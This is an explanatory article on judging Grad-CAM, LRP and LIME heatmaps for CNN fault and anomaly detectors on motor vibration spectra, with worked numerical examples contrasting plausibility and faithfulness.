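# Judging explanations of CNN fault and anomaly detectors: Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME compared with labelled features

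## Fault detectors, heatmaps and two standards for judging them

Manufacturers and plant operators use convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to detect faults in machines and defects in products. The network takes a vibration recording or a camera image and outputs a label, such as "healthy" or "faulty". The calculation involves too many numbers for anyone to follow, so engineers often add a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Researchers judge heatmaps by how well they match what people expect and by how well they match what the network computed, two standards that are easy to confuse.

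Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*, trained CNNs to tell a balanced motor shaft from one with a weight attached off-centre. Suppose such a network outputs "imbalance" for an electric motor in a plant, and a heatmap marks one narrow band of vibration frequencies. An engineer deciding whether to believe the output could be asking whether the motor is really out of balance, or whether the network had a sound basis for its output. The heatmap helps answer either question only if it correctly shows what the network used.

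### Spectra, resonances and orders

The recordings came from a test rig that Mey, Neudeck and colleagues (2020) describe in *Machine Learning-Based Unbalance Detection of a Rotating Shaft Using Vibration Data*. A motor turns a shaft carrying a small nylon disc with recesses for weights. The team recorded vibrations with the disc empty and with four degrees of imbalance, from 3.3 grams at 14 mm from the axis to 6.6 grams at 23 mm. The speed ranged from about 630 to 2,330 revolutions per minute, and the vibration sensors took 4,096 readings per second.

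An off-centre weight pulls on the shaft with the force

F = m r ω²

where m is the mass, r its distance from the axis and ω the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 2,000 RPM the strongest imbalance on the rig pulls with about 6.7 newtons, and at half that speed with a quarter of the force. The direction of the pull turns with the shaft, so a sensor fixed to the bearing block registers one push per turn. A shaft at 2,000 RPM makes 33.3 turns per second, and the imbalance therefore appears as vibration at 33.3 hertz (Hz). This is the rotation frequency.

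To see it, engineers compute a spectrum with the Fourier transform, which splits a stretch of signal into its component frequencies and gives the strength of each. One second of data from the rig yields 2,048 usable values, roughly one for every hertz. According to *Novel Investigation of Influence of Torsional Load on Unbalance Fault Indicators* (Askari, Gelman and Ball, 2025), engineers normally diagnose imbalance from the strength of the vibration at the rotation frequency. But this strength also rises with speed, so a stronger peak does not necessarily mean a worse fault.

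Real spectra contain more than that one peak. *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems* (Junqueira, Umezu and colleagues, 2026) lists structural resonances and harmonics, which are vibrations at whole multiples of the rotation frequency. Imbalance sometimes excites harmonics too, according to NPTEL's university course text *Vibration Based Condition Monitoring in Rotating Machineries*. But harmonics are not unique to imbalance. *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* uses the energy at one, two and three times the rotation frequency as a sign of both imbalance and misaligned shafts.

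A resonance is a frequency at which a structure, such as the frame or the motor mount, vibrates readily. This frequency stays the same whatever the speed of the shaft. When a machine runs up to speed, its rotation frequency or one of the harmonics excites the resonances it passes, according to Brüel & Kjær, a maker of vibration instruments. Mey and colleagues also trained networks without convolutional layers on the spectra, and all of these lost accuracy around 1,200 and 1,550 RPM. The team suspected that resonant vibration in the rig was masking the imbalance.

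Engineers often describe vibrations in machines that change speed by order, which is the vibration's frequency divided by the rotation frequency. An order 1 vibration repeats once per turn. Siemens' *What's an Order?* gives the example of an order 2 vibration at 600 RPM, which has a frequency of 20 Hz. A fan with six blades produces an order 6 vibration at any speed. The table compares three vibrations at two speeds, assuming a frame that resonates at 100 Hz.

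| Vibration | Frequency at 1,000 RPM | Frequency at 2,000 RPM | Order at 1,000 RPM | Order at 2,000 RPM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once per turn | 16.7 Hz | 33.3 Hz | 1 | 1 |
| Third harmonic | 50 Hz | 100 Hz | 3 | 3 |
| Resonance of the frame | 100 Hz | 100 Hz | 6 | 3 |

At 2,000 RPM the third harmonic and the resonance have the same frequency, so separating them requires spectra from a range of speeds. A frequency-RPM map stacks these spectra into one picture, with frequency along one axis and speed along the other. Vibrations tied to the rotation form sloping lines on it, and resonances form lines parallel to the speed axis. On an order-RPM map, vibrations tied to the rotation run parallel to the speed axis, and resonances curve.

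The software makes the order map by resampling the signal at equal steps of shaft angle instead of time. This also largely removes the smearing that occurs in an ordinary spectrum when the shaft speed changes during the measuring window, which spreads each peak across neighbouring frequencies. A finer frequency resolution makes the smearing worse because it needs a longer window. MathWorks' *Order Analysis of a Vibration Signal* demonstrates the benefit on simulated data from a helicopter cabin. After resampling, the strongest vibration is found at four times the speed of the main rotor, which has four blades.

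Mey and Neufeld drew their heatmaps on the same two kinds of map, so a reader can check whether the heatmaps highlight lines that move with the speed, as lines caused by an imbalance should, or lines that stay fixed.

### What the network does with a spectrum

A CNN slides small filters, each a short list of weights, along the spectrum or across an image. At every position it multiplies the neighbouring input values by the weights and adds up the results, so the sum is large wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern, for instance a narrow peak. The row of sums is a feature map. A pooling step then shortens it by keeping only the largest value in each small stretch, and further filters detect combinations of these patterns. The last layers turn the feature maps into one score per class. Mey and Neufeld's networks have two rounds of filtering and pooling, followed by two ordinary layers,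 the second with one output for each of the two classes.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can do this with any pattern that separates the two sets of recordings, so it need not use the rotation frequency. Mey and Neufeld note that a machine's vibration can change considerably with something as minor as how tightly its screws are fastened. If all the faulty recordings come from one assembly of the machine and all the healthy ones from another, a network could learn to recognise the assembly. That would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. To make the evaluation more meaningful, the team behind the rig took the imbalance apart and refitted it between the training and evaluation recordings. High accuracy on the second set is therefore some evidence against this kind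 of shortcut, though it does not show which frequencies the network uses.

Heatmaps are supposed to fill that gap. Grad-CAM computes one by combining the network's last feature maps, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) by passing the output score backwards through the layers, and LIME by altering the input many times and recording how the output responds. Anyone can see whether a heatmap covers the scratch in a photograph of a scratched part, but a reader needs to know some physics to interpret a heatmap of a spectrum.

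### Fault classifiers and anomaly detectors

The motor network is a fault classifier: it learned from labelled examples of both healthy and faulty running. An anomaly detector in the strict sense learns only or mainly from normal data and scores how unusual a new input is. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In formal terms, an input x is an anomaly if

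p⁺(x) ≤ τ

where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold. If the training data hold labelled examples that represent both the normal and the anomalous cases, they argue, the task is ordinary classification and not anomaly detection in the strict sense.

A classifier separates two known groups, while an anomaly detector learns the limits of the normal group and flags anything outside them, including faults that nobody has recorded before. Many plants have to start with an anomaly detector because faulty examples are scarce and expensive to collect. *Spectrogram-Based CNN Autoencoder for One-Class Anomaly Detection in Machining Vibration Signals* is a 2026 paper on an anomaly detector in this strict sense. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal inputs, so an input that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual.

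Much of the literature uses "anomaly detection" for both. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) applies Grad-CAM and related methods to a network that sorts signals into two classes. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) reports on supervised models in a dairy plant, tested on 258 records with a labelled anomalous class. Under the stricter usage, both papers are about classifiers. Mey and Neufeld are more careful and leave open whether comparable methods would work for anomaly detection.

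A classifier's heatmap concerns the evidence for one class over another. A strict anomaly detector has no second class, so its heatmap has to account for distance from normal. Labels are also harder to get for an anomaly detector, because an engineer can mark in advance where an imbalance should appear but not where an unknown fault will.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most of this work uses definitions from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A heatmap is faithful if the parts it marks are the parts the network used. Some papers use the term "fidelity" for faithfulness.

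Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue against using human-supplied labels, which reflect assumptions about what the model *should* do and so bias the test towards plausibility. A comparison with labelled features therefore mainly measures plausibility. Whether it can also reveal anything about faithfulness is disputed.

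They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

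Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. There is also no single agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

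Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the engineer expects a mark at order 1. The network might rely on order 1, or on a resonance that happened to change when someone refitted the disc.

| Network relies on | Heatmap marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Resonance | Order 1 | Yes | No |
| Resonance | Resonance | No | Yes |
| Order 1 | Resonance | No | No |

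The engineer can see what the heatmap marks but not what the network relies on. A mark at order 1 looks the same whether the network is sound or relies on the resonance. In the second case, the engineer approves a detector that may fail the next time somebody tightens the screws. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a heatmap highlights the cat in a picture although the model relied on the litter box. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the explanation for the real basis for the prediction.

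A mark on the resonance is just as ambiguous. The network may be bad, or the heatmap may be wrong, in which case the engineer could scrap a good detector. The table leaves out a third possibility, that the engineer's expectation was too narrow. Imbalance can excite a resonance, so the resonance may carry real information about the fault.

Mey and Neufeld propose that a plant engineer could catch the classifier's mistakes directly by comparing the heatmap's marks with the known orders at which many defects produce signals. This is reasonable, but it works only as far as the heatmap is faithful to the classifier, and the comparison does not establish that. In tests with shortcuts that the experimenters controlled, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that fidelity could not be inferred from plausibility.

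### Who needs which property

Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, that plant engineers want to know which signs the model relied on and whether those signs fit the physics of the fault. The first is a question of faithfulness and the second of plausibility. An operator acting on an alarm needs both. When a heatmap marks familiar orders, the operator can check the alarm against other evidence more quickly. But the operator is poorly placed to notice when a convincing heatmap is wrong, and so depends on somebody having tested the method beforehand.

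A developer looking for errors needs faithfulness above all. An implausible heatmap may be the most useful, because it can expose a shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg's second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), says that after a wrong output a developer must decide whether the model used the wrong part of the input or used the right part and drew the wrong conclusion. The remedies differ, and an unfaithful heatmap would point to the wrong one. Mey and Neufeld suggest that developers could also drop frequencies that the heatmaps mark as irrelevant and train a smaller network on the rest. An unfaithful heatmap would do less lasting harm here, since a fall in accuracy after retraining would reveal the error.

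Auditors need faithfulness too. Tang and colleagues note that operators in aviation, nuclear power and petrochemicals have to be able to trace faults over the whole life of their equipment. That record would be wrong if it gave a plausible reason that the network never used. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* similarly treats plausibility as important but not indispensable in biomedical decisions. Tang and colleagues also caution that a heatmap is evidence of what the model relied on, not proof of what caused the fault in the machine.

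A faithful explanation can still be useless. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg discuss text models in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because the predicting component received no other input. Yet the selecting component could encode the answer in the position of the words, for instance by choosing from the beginning of the text for one class and from the end for the other. Someone who read the words for their meaning would then learn nothing about the decision. A faithful heatmap that spread small scores over all 2,048 values of a spectrum would be little more useful to a technician.

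## How Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME compute a heatmap

Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME can produce quite different heatmaps for the same output even when all three are computed correctly. We can see why from a spectrum reduced to three bands: the fundamental (vibration at the rotation frequency), one harmonic, and one resonance of the frame.

Tang and colleagues sort methods for explaining trained fault detectors into two groups. Class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, show which parts of the input the network relied on. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to the output, as LRP and LIME try to do.

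### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each feature map, also called a channel, comes from one filter. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues chose this layer in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a compromise, because its neurons respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and its maps still preserve position.

The method first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every channel. The gradient is the amount by which the score would rise, per unit, if that value rose slightly. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients within each channel to get one weight per channel:

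α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂y/∂A_k,i

Here y is the score of the class, A_k,i is the value of channel k at position i, and Z is the number of positions. A positive α_k means that more activity in the channel would, on average, raise the score. Next, the method adds up the channels with these weights and removes negative results:

L_i = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k,i )

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to show only evidence for the class, and because the maps sometimes highlighted other objects without it. The last step enlarges L to the size of the input by interpolation. Grad-CAM needs little computation, because it takes only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

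Suppose the last layer has two channels, with the values (0, 4, 0) and (3, 1, 9) over the fundamental, the harmonic and the resonance, and that the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. The first channel contributes (0, 2, 0) and the second (−0.6, −0.2, −1.8). They add up to (−0.6, 1.8, −1.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 1.8, 0), so the map marks only the harmonic. The resonance produced the strongest activity, but in a channel that has a negative weight for the class. The finished map does not show this, because ReLU sets the values for both the fundamental and the resonance to zero.

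One detail differs between implementations. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the score before softmax, the final step that turns the scores into probabilities. Mey and Neufeld took it after softmax. For two classes, with p the probability of "faulty", the gradient is then

∂p/∂A = p(1 − p) · (∂y_faulty/∂A − ∂y_healthy/∂A)

The map now explains why one class scores higher than the other, which is arguably what an engineer wants from a fault detector. The factor p(1 − p) is more of a problem because it shrinks as the network becomes more certain, from 0.0475 at 95% certainty to about 0.0001 at 99.99%. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 cancels the factor, unless the computer has already rounded it to zero, which leaves no map. Mey and Neufeld avoided this by training the network towards targets of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1.

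Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In VGG, a widely used image network, the last feature maps measure 14 × 14 for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so each value covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels. A spectrum of 2,048 values has 512 positions of about 4 Hz each after two pooling steps that each halve its length, which would be fine enough to separate most harmonics. After five such steps, each position would cover 32 Hz, nearly the whole distance between neighbouring orders at 2,000 RPM.

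Enlarging the map also assumes that a position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "a huge leap of trust", although it accepts that CNNs roughly keep information in place.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a more serious problem in the averaging step. Grad-CAM applies the same weight to a whole channel, but the later layers may treat the channel's positions very differently. They may even ignore some of them. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

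H_i = Σ_k (∂y/∂A_k,i) · A_k,i

The two channels above show how much the methods' maps can differ. The gradients in the table average to the weights used before, 0.5 and −0.2, so Grad-CAM's map does not change. Both maps are shown after ReLU.

| | Fundamental | Harmonic | Resonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel 1, value | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Channel 2, value | 3 | 1 | 9 |
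| Channel 2, gradient | −1.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| HiResCAM map | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

If a single linear layer follows, the harmonic has no effect on this network's output, because both gradients at the harmonic are zero. All the positive evidence comes from the resonance. Grad-CAM still marks the harmonic, because the first channel is active there and has a positive average gradient, so an engineer who expected to see the harmonic would find the map convincing.

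Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM cannot make this mistake if the network ends in one fully connected layer, which connects every feature value to every output. The score is then a sum of weights times values, plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so when HiResCAM multiplies each value by its gradient, it gets exactly what each position contributes to that sum. If the network instead averages each channel before its one final layer, all gradients within a channel are equal, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing and the two methods produce the same map. Several standard image networks are built this way, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

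Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on networks like the motor network, which passes its feature maps through two fully connected layers. They advise anyone who needs trustworthy explanations in a sensitive application to build the network with a single final layer.

Experiments comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on photographs suggest that people would not notice when Grad-CAM highlights areas the network did not use. Forty-two crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without being told which method made each map. For most of the 20 kinds of object, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, at 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on another. Yet HiResCAM's maps were the faithful ones, because both networks ended in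 one fully connected layer. On chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, approached the question by building networks that cannot use part of the image. They first prove a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, one pooling step and one linear layer, in which all weights leading from the lower half of the image are zero. The remaining weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) satisfies

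E[L_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖₂

where V is the number of filters, h × w and h′ × w′ are the sizes of the feature map before and after pooling, τ is the spread of the random weights and ‖m‖₂ measures the brightness of the patch of image at that position. The bound holds in the unused half too. So Grad-CAM tends to mark any place where the image is bright, whether or not the network uses it.

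In the theorem, the random weights average to zero, so the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected value is above zero because ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. This result has little bearing on a trained network, whose weights are no longer random.

In the experiment, the team trained a version of VGG on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a block of weights fixed at zero so that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The true class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the fixed zeros. The team then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the bottom rows and another of the same kind above them. For each heatmap, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the bottom rows and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.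 Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other, and HiResCAM scored zero on both. A map spread evenly over the picture would score 49%. Grad-CAM therefore favoured the part of the picture that the network used, but it also marked animals that could not have influenced the output.

HiResCAM made a different error in this test, leaving the lower 61% of the picture blank although only the lowest 24% was cut off. Features near the top of the last layer depend on pixels much further down, but the enlarged map shows these features at the top. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in the feature map and does not cover errors in converting them to pixels or hertz.

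### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the output score among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call each share "relevance" and start by setting the relevance of the output neuron equal to its score. The basic rule, LRP-Z, then splits each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

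R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and R_i←j is the share of that relevance that goes back to neuron i. The contribution z_ij is the output of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j. The denominator z_j is the sum of all these contributions plus neuron j's constant bias, b_j. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the input.

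Suppose a very simple network computes

score = 2 × harmonic + 0.1 × resonance

and ignores the fundamental. A recording from a faulty motor has a harmonic of 0.4 and a resonance of 10. The score is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, and LRP-Z gives the harmonic 0.8 and the resonance 1.0.

These shares add up to the score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation and treat it as the defining property of LRP. Biases disturb it, since the shares that a neuron hands back add up to

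Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

If the example had a bias of −1.4, so that any score above zero meant "faulty", the score would be 0.4. The inputs would still receive 0.8 and 1.0, so the map would show 1.8 units of evidence for a score of 0.4. The bias would account for the difference.

LRP-Z can also produce enormous values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because z_j is then close to zero. The epsilon variant prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

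R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

LRP-ε reduces the relevance passed back through weakly activated neurons. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with z_j = 0.1 passes back half as much as under LRP-Z, and one with z_j = 10 passes back 99% as much. A larger ε therefore produces a sparser map and loses more relevance during the backward pass.

A third rule, alpha-beta, distributes relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, and the factors α and β set how much each group gets. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1, whereas *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) requires α − β = 1 because its version of the rule subtracts the second term. Anyone reusing published settings has to check which convention the source follows.

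The choice of LRP rule can change a map completely. The table uses Bach and colleagues' convention to show this for a neuron without a bias that receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, and has a relevance of 2.

| Rule | Supporting input (+3) | Opposing input (−1) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-Z | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
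| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = β = ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With α = β = ½, an input that lowered the neuron's value receives as much positive relevance as the one that raised it. Every rule in the table except epsilon satisfies conservation, so conservation is poor evidence that a map is right. Bach and colleagues describe LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can meet with different results, and they give an example of a rule that conserves relevance exactly but makes every input appear to support the output.

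People often use different LRP rules in different layers, following rules of thumb. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has rigorously validated these rules of thumb, and uses an automatic search to tune the settings for each layer of VGG. On the same network, settings tuned to concentrate the map on few pixels picked out the edges of objects, while settings tuned for faithfulness or stability produced broad regions.

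Mey and Neufeld used LRP-Z because it gave clearer maps than the alternatives they tried. Greater clarity doesn't show that a map is more faithful to the network.

### Why LRP-Z equals gradient times input

On a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU and max pooling, LRP-Z gives exactly the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, provided the biases stay in the denominator. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) derived this in *Not Just a Black Box*, although Bach and colleagues had stressed that LRP needs no derivatives.

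One hidden layer is enough to see how it works. Let hidden neuron j compute z_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j and output h_j = ReLU(z_j), and let the score be S = Σ_j v_j h_j + c. LRP-Z starts with relevance S at the output, so hidden neuron j receives

R_j = (v_j h_j / S) · S = v_j h_j

Input i then receives

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij x_i / z_j) · v_j h_j

If neuron j is active, h_j equals z_j and the two cancel. If it is inactive, h_j is zero and the term disappears. What remains is

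R_i = x_i · Σ_(active j) w_ij v_j = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

The sum over active neurons is the gradient of the score with respect to x_i, because a small change in the input reaches the output only through those neurons. In a deeper network, the same cancellation happens at each layer. Max pooling doesn't change this, because both LRP and the gradient send everything back only to the value that pooling kept.

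Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. When ε is negligibly small, the epsilon rule always gives the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function f at its input z. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, the slope at z = 0.01 is about 0.25 but the ratio is about 50, so a neuron with z near zero can dominate the map. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

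The result also makes LRP-Z easier to understand on ReLU networks, because a single ordinary gradient calculation gives the same map. The small denominator cancels out, so it can't produce enormous values.

### Loud inputs

Multiplying by the input can give a strong vibration a high heatmap score even if the network gives it little weight. In the three-band example, the network weights the harmonic 20 times as heavily as the resonance, but the resonance is 25 times as strong, so it scores higher, 1.0 against 0.8.

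If healthy motors have a harmonic of 0 and the same resonance of 10, replacing the faulty motor's harmonic with the healthy value lowers the score by 0.8. Replacing its resonance leaves the score unchanged, so only the harmonic matters by this measure.

Both answers are correct. LRP-Z shows what makes up the score, more than half of which comes from the resonance. The swap shows why this motor scored higher than a healthy one, and the resonance contributes nothing to that difference. An engineer who asks why the alarm went off probably wants the second answer, so an LRP-Z map that highlights the resonance could mislead them into thinking the network had learned to tell the classes apart by a property of the frame.

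Ancona and colleagues illustrate a related difference with two investments, where capital after ten years is 1.05 times the amount put into the first plus 10 times the amount put into the second. An extra dollar earns more in the second. But if someone invested $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. Ranking the investments by weight therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

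LRP-Z and the swap give different results because LRP-Z measures each input against zero, while the swap measures it against a healthy motor. Suppose the engineers subtracted the healthy averages from every spectrum and adjusted the network's bias so that its outputs stayed the same. The faulty motor's inputs would then be 0.4 and 0, and LRP-Z would give 0.8 and 0, in agreement with the swap. A routine decision about how to scale the data can therefore change the map without changing the classifier's behaviour.

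LRP-Z also cannot mark something that is absent, because an input of zero multiplied by any gradient is zero. It therefore cannot mark the missing harmonic by which a healthy motor is recognised. Bach and colleagues point out that absence can be evidence. A handwritten 1, for example, is a 1 partly because it lacks the bar that would make it a 7. In their first experiments on handwritten digits, they had shifted the data so that the average pixel was zero. This gave blank pixels a nonzero value, so they could receive relevance.

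Mey and Neufeld observed that their LRP-Z maps looked like the input with altered brightness. The maps also highlighted constant tones that were useless for telling the classes apart, as one would expect from gradient times input.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, adapted LIME to a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft engine will last. The network's input has 20 series of 160 time steps, or 3,200 values, which is too many to test separately.

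The first step is therefore to cut the input into segments. Solís-Martín and colleagues tried equal windows and also windows placed so that the values within each stay close to their average. LIME then makes altered copies of the input, in each of which it replaces a random selection of segments. A row of ones and zeros records which segments each copy keeps. The network processes every copy, and copies that resemble the original more closely get a higher weight. Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

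L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, π_x is the weighting by proximity to the input x, L measures how badly g reproduces the network's outputs, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Mey and Neufeld used ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. In that case the quantity to minimise is

Σ_n π_n · ( f(x_n) − c_0 − Σ_s c_s u_ns )² + λ Σ_s c_s²

where x_n is the nth altered copy, π_n is its weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number u_ns is 1 if copy n keeps segment s and 0 if it does not. The coefficient c_s becomes the heatmap score of segment s and estimates how much the output depends on keeping it.

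In the three-band example the score is linear, so LIME recovers it exactly if the penalty is negligible. The result still depends on what replaces a missing band. Solís-Martín and colleagues list five options: zeros, ones, the segment's mean, and two kinds of random noise. The table compares some of these with the other methods, including the gradient on its own.

| Method and setting | Fundamental | Harmonic | Resonance |
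| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| LRP-Z | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LIME, replacing with zeros | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LIME, replacing with ones | 0 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| LIME, replacing with healthy values | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LIME, healthy values, harmonic and resonance in one segment | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Replacing a segment with ones makes the harmonic look like evidence against a fault, because 1 is higher than its actual value of 0.4. Using the segment's own mean would flatten a narrow peak but barely change a broad hump, so the map would understate the hump's importance. Replacement can also produce spectra unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output on these may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. This is partly why Mey and Neufeld's variant, Global LIME, fills the removed segments with data from the opposite class.

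In the last row, a segment boundary falls in the wrong place. The resonance gets a score of 0.8 only because it shares a segment with the harmonic. Narrower segments would separate them, but each would have less effect on the output, and LIME would need more copies to measure it. Mey and Neufeld found that their results depended strongly on the number of segments and the number of features. They averaged the maps from many combinations of these settings, which makes the result steadier, but the average can still be wrong if most of the maps share the same error.

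Sampling also makes LIME's results vary. Three segments allow only eight combinations, but 20 allow more than a million, and LIME tries a small random selection. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Sensor-Based Gait Analysis*, a paper on detecting bone and muscle loss from the way people walk, notes that repeated runs give different results for this reason. The paper adds that the kernel width, which determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original, is hard to choose for data in tables.

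The kernel width can strongly affect LIME's scores when either of two inputs gives the network the same information. Suppose the network outputs 1 if at least one of two harmonics is present and 0 if both are missing. If all four combinations count equally, LIME gives each harmonic a score of 0.5. A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy that lacks both harmonics. The output is 1 for the other three copies, so both scores fall to about zero, and the network appears to ignore the only two inputs it uses. The same happens if the random selection leaves out the copy that lacks both harmonics.

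Ancona and colleagues saw a similar effect when they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded how the output changed. Only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. They also proved that better settings cannot fully solve the problem. Scores from gradient times input, LRP with the epsilon rule and the removal of one input at a time correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the network behaves linearly. A single score per input cannot show that two inputs can stand in for each other. LIME has the same limitation because its linear model gives each segment a single coefficient.

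## What agreement with labelled features can and cannot prove

Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME can give different heatmaps for the same output, so researchers need a way to choose between them. A popular way is to label the features that should matter before looking at any heatmap, then measure how well each heatmap matches the labels. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a survey of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most commonly measured property.

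### The premises of the test

Suppose an engineer labels order 1 as the sign of an imbalance, and a heatmap for the output "imbalance" marks order 1. The engineer concludes that the heatmap is faithful. This takes three things for granted:

- The label is right and complete, so order 1 carries information about the fault and nothing else in the spectrum does.
- The network uses order 1 and nothing else.
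- A good explanation marks what the network uses.

If all three conditions hold, a heatmap that marks a resonance instead of the labelled feature must be wrong. If any of them might be false, the mismatch may be due to the label, the network or the method. The score can't be used to tell which, because it is equally bad in each case.

A match proves even less. The premises imply that a faithful heatmap will mark order 1, but an unfaithful one may mark it too. For example, a method that always marked the strongest peak would often mark order 1 on an unbalanced motor, regardless of what the network did.

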